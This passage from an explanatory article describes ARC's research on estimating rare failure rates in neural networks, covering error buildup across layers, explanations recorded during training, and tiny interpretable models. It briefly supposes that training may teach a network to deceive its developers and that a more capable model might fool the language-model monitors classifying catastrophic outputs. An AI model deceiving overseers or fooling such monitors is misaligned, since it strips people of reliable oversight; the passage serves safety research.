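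Henry also investigated why the error builds up. Given the true means and covariances entering the last layer, one step of the method had an error of only 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The extra error came from chaining 32 steps. Resetting the means to their true values at every layer nearly eliminated it, but resetting only the covariances made the result worse, because errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling errors in the means.

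For the same reason, corrections that were almost exact for a single layer made the full calculation worse. Henry instead fitted corrections to the flawed estimates that the method produces at each layer, which reduced the error about eightfold. The repaired method now relies on sampling, because it runs the network on 4,096 inputs to measure some of the higher-order statistics. Noise in those measurements caused about half of its remaining error.

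The contest measured average outputs, where sampling is strongest. It did not test rare events, so it doesn't overturn Wu and colleagues' results for those. But it does show that the advantage they found at two and four layers can't be assumed to hold in modern language models, which often have dozens of layers and a more complicated architecture.

### Where would the explanation come from?

Unlike a random network, a trained network has learned structure that needs an explanation π, and that explanation is useful only if it can be found. ARC therefore proposes a second version of the principle, in which a program builds the explanation during training. The program would record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, and would take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, a safety estimate would double the total time, which ARC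 considers a small sacrifice if it prevents a catastrophe.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure may require watching the network being trained. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can extract anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, efficient analysis of the finished network would reveal no more than testing it. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by observing the network's structure during training, before it is hidden. That would not help with a network whose training nobody had monitored, such as one downloaded from the internet.

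The explanation π also has to be correct, but ARC does not require the estimator to check it. If π included the false claim that three conditions were independent, the estimator could repeat the 10¹² error from the opening example. ARC replies that a proof of the second version of the principle would guarantee accuracy, averaged over the random choices made in training. But as with the original principle, the guarantee is only that the squared error is no worse than sampling's, and sampling can miss a one-in-a-billion failure entirely.

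Some facts can't be explained by anything inside the network. A language model may complete "Barack" with "Obama" because the names appeared together in its training text, and no analysis of the weights could derive that from anything simpler. How often users ask for medical advice is another such fact. ARC currently plans to learn these facts from samples of real data and to use mechanistic analysis only for what the network does with them. ARC reasons that training has optimised the network to look good to its developers, and may have taught it to deceive them, while nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. ARC has done little detailed work on this part of the plan.

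Estimating the rate of a failure also requires a precise definition of failure. In ARC's scheme, a second program classifies each output as catastrophic or not, perhaps by having several language models examine it at length. A model more capable than these might fool them into classifying a catastrophic output as safe. The calculation would then give the probability of a detected catastrophic output, which could be much lower than the probability of any catastrophic output.

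### Progress on trained networks

Wu and Hilton's experiments did use trained networks, but their method based on internal structure did worse than a search for bad inputs. Wu and colleagues cite work by Fischer and others that used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as reading handwritten digits. In their own test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by lowering a calculated loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. It shows that the estimates can guide training, which is how ARC would like to reduce the rates of rare failures, but it is still far from calculating a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

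ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation is unlikely to work here, because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the network with a polynomial and believes it can learn its coefficients during training, as part of the explanation. The average output then depends on an infinite sum of terms built from these coefficients. ARC can approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but as of 2025 it had only a partial solution for more moderate sizes.

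So far, researchers have fully explained only tiny trained networks. ARC's AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to 4o4-ai's *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, the largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

For larger networks, ARC proposes describing the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, and then adapting the methods for random weights to that distribution. Nobody has yet shown how to do this in general. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. The researcher said that success on simple examples would be a major advance and continued failure a serious warning sign for the programme.
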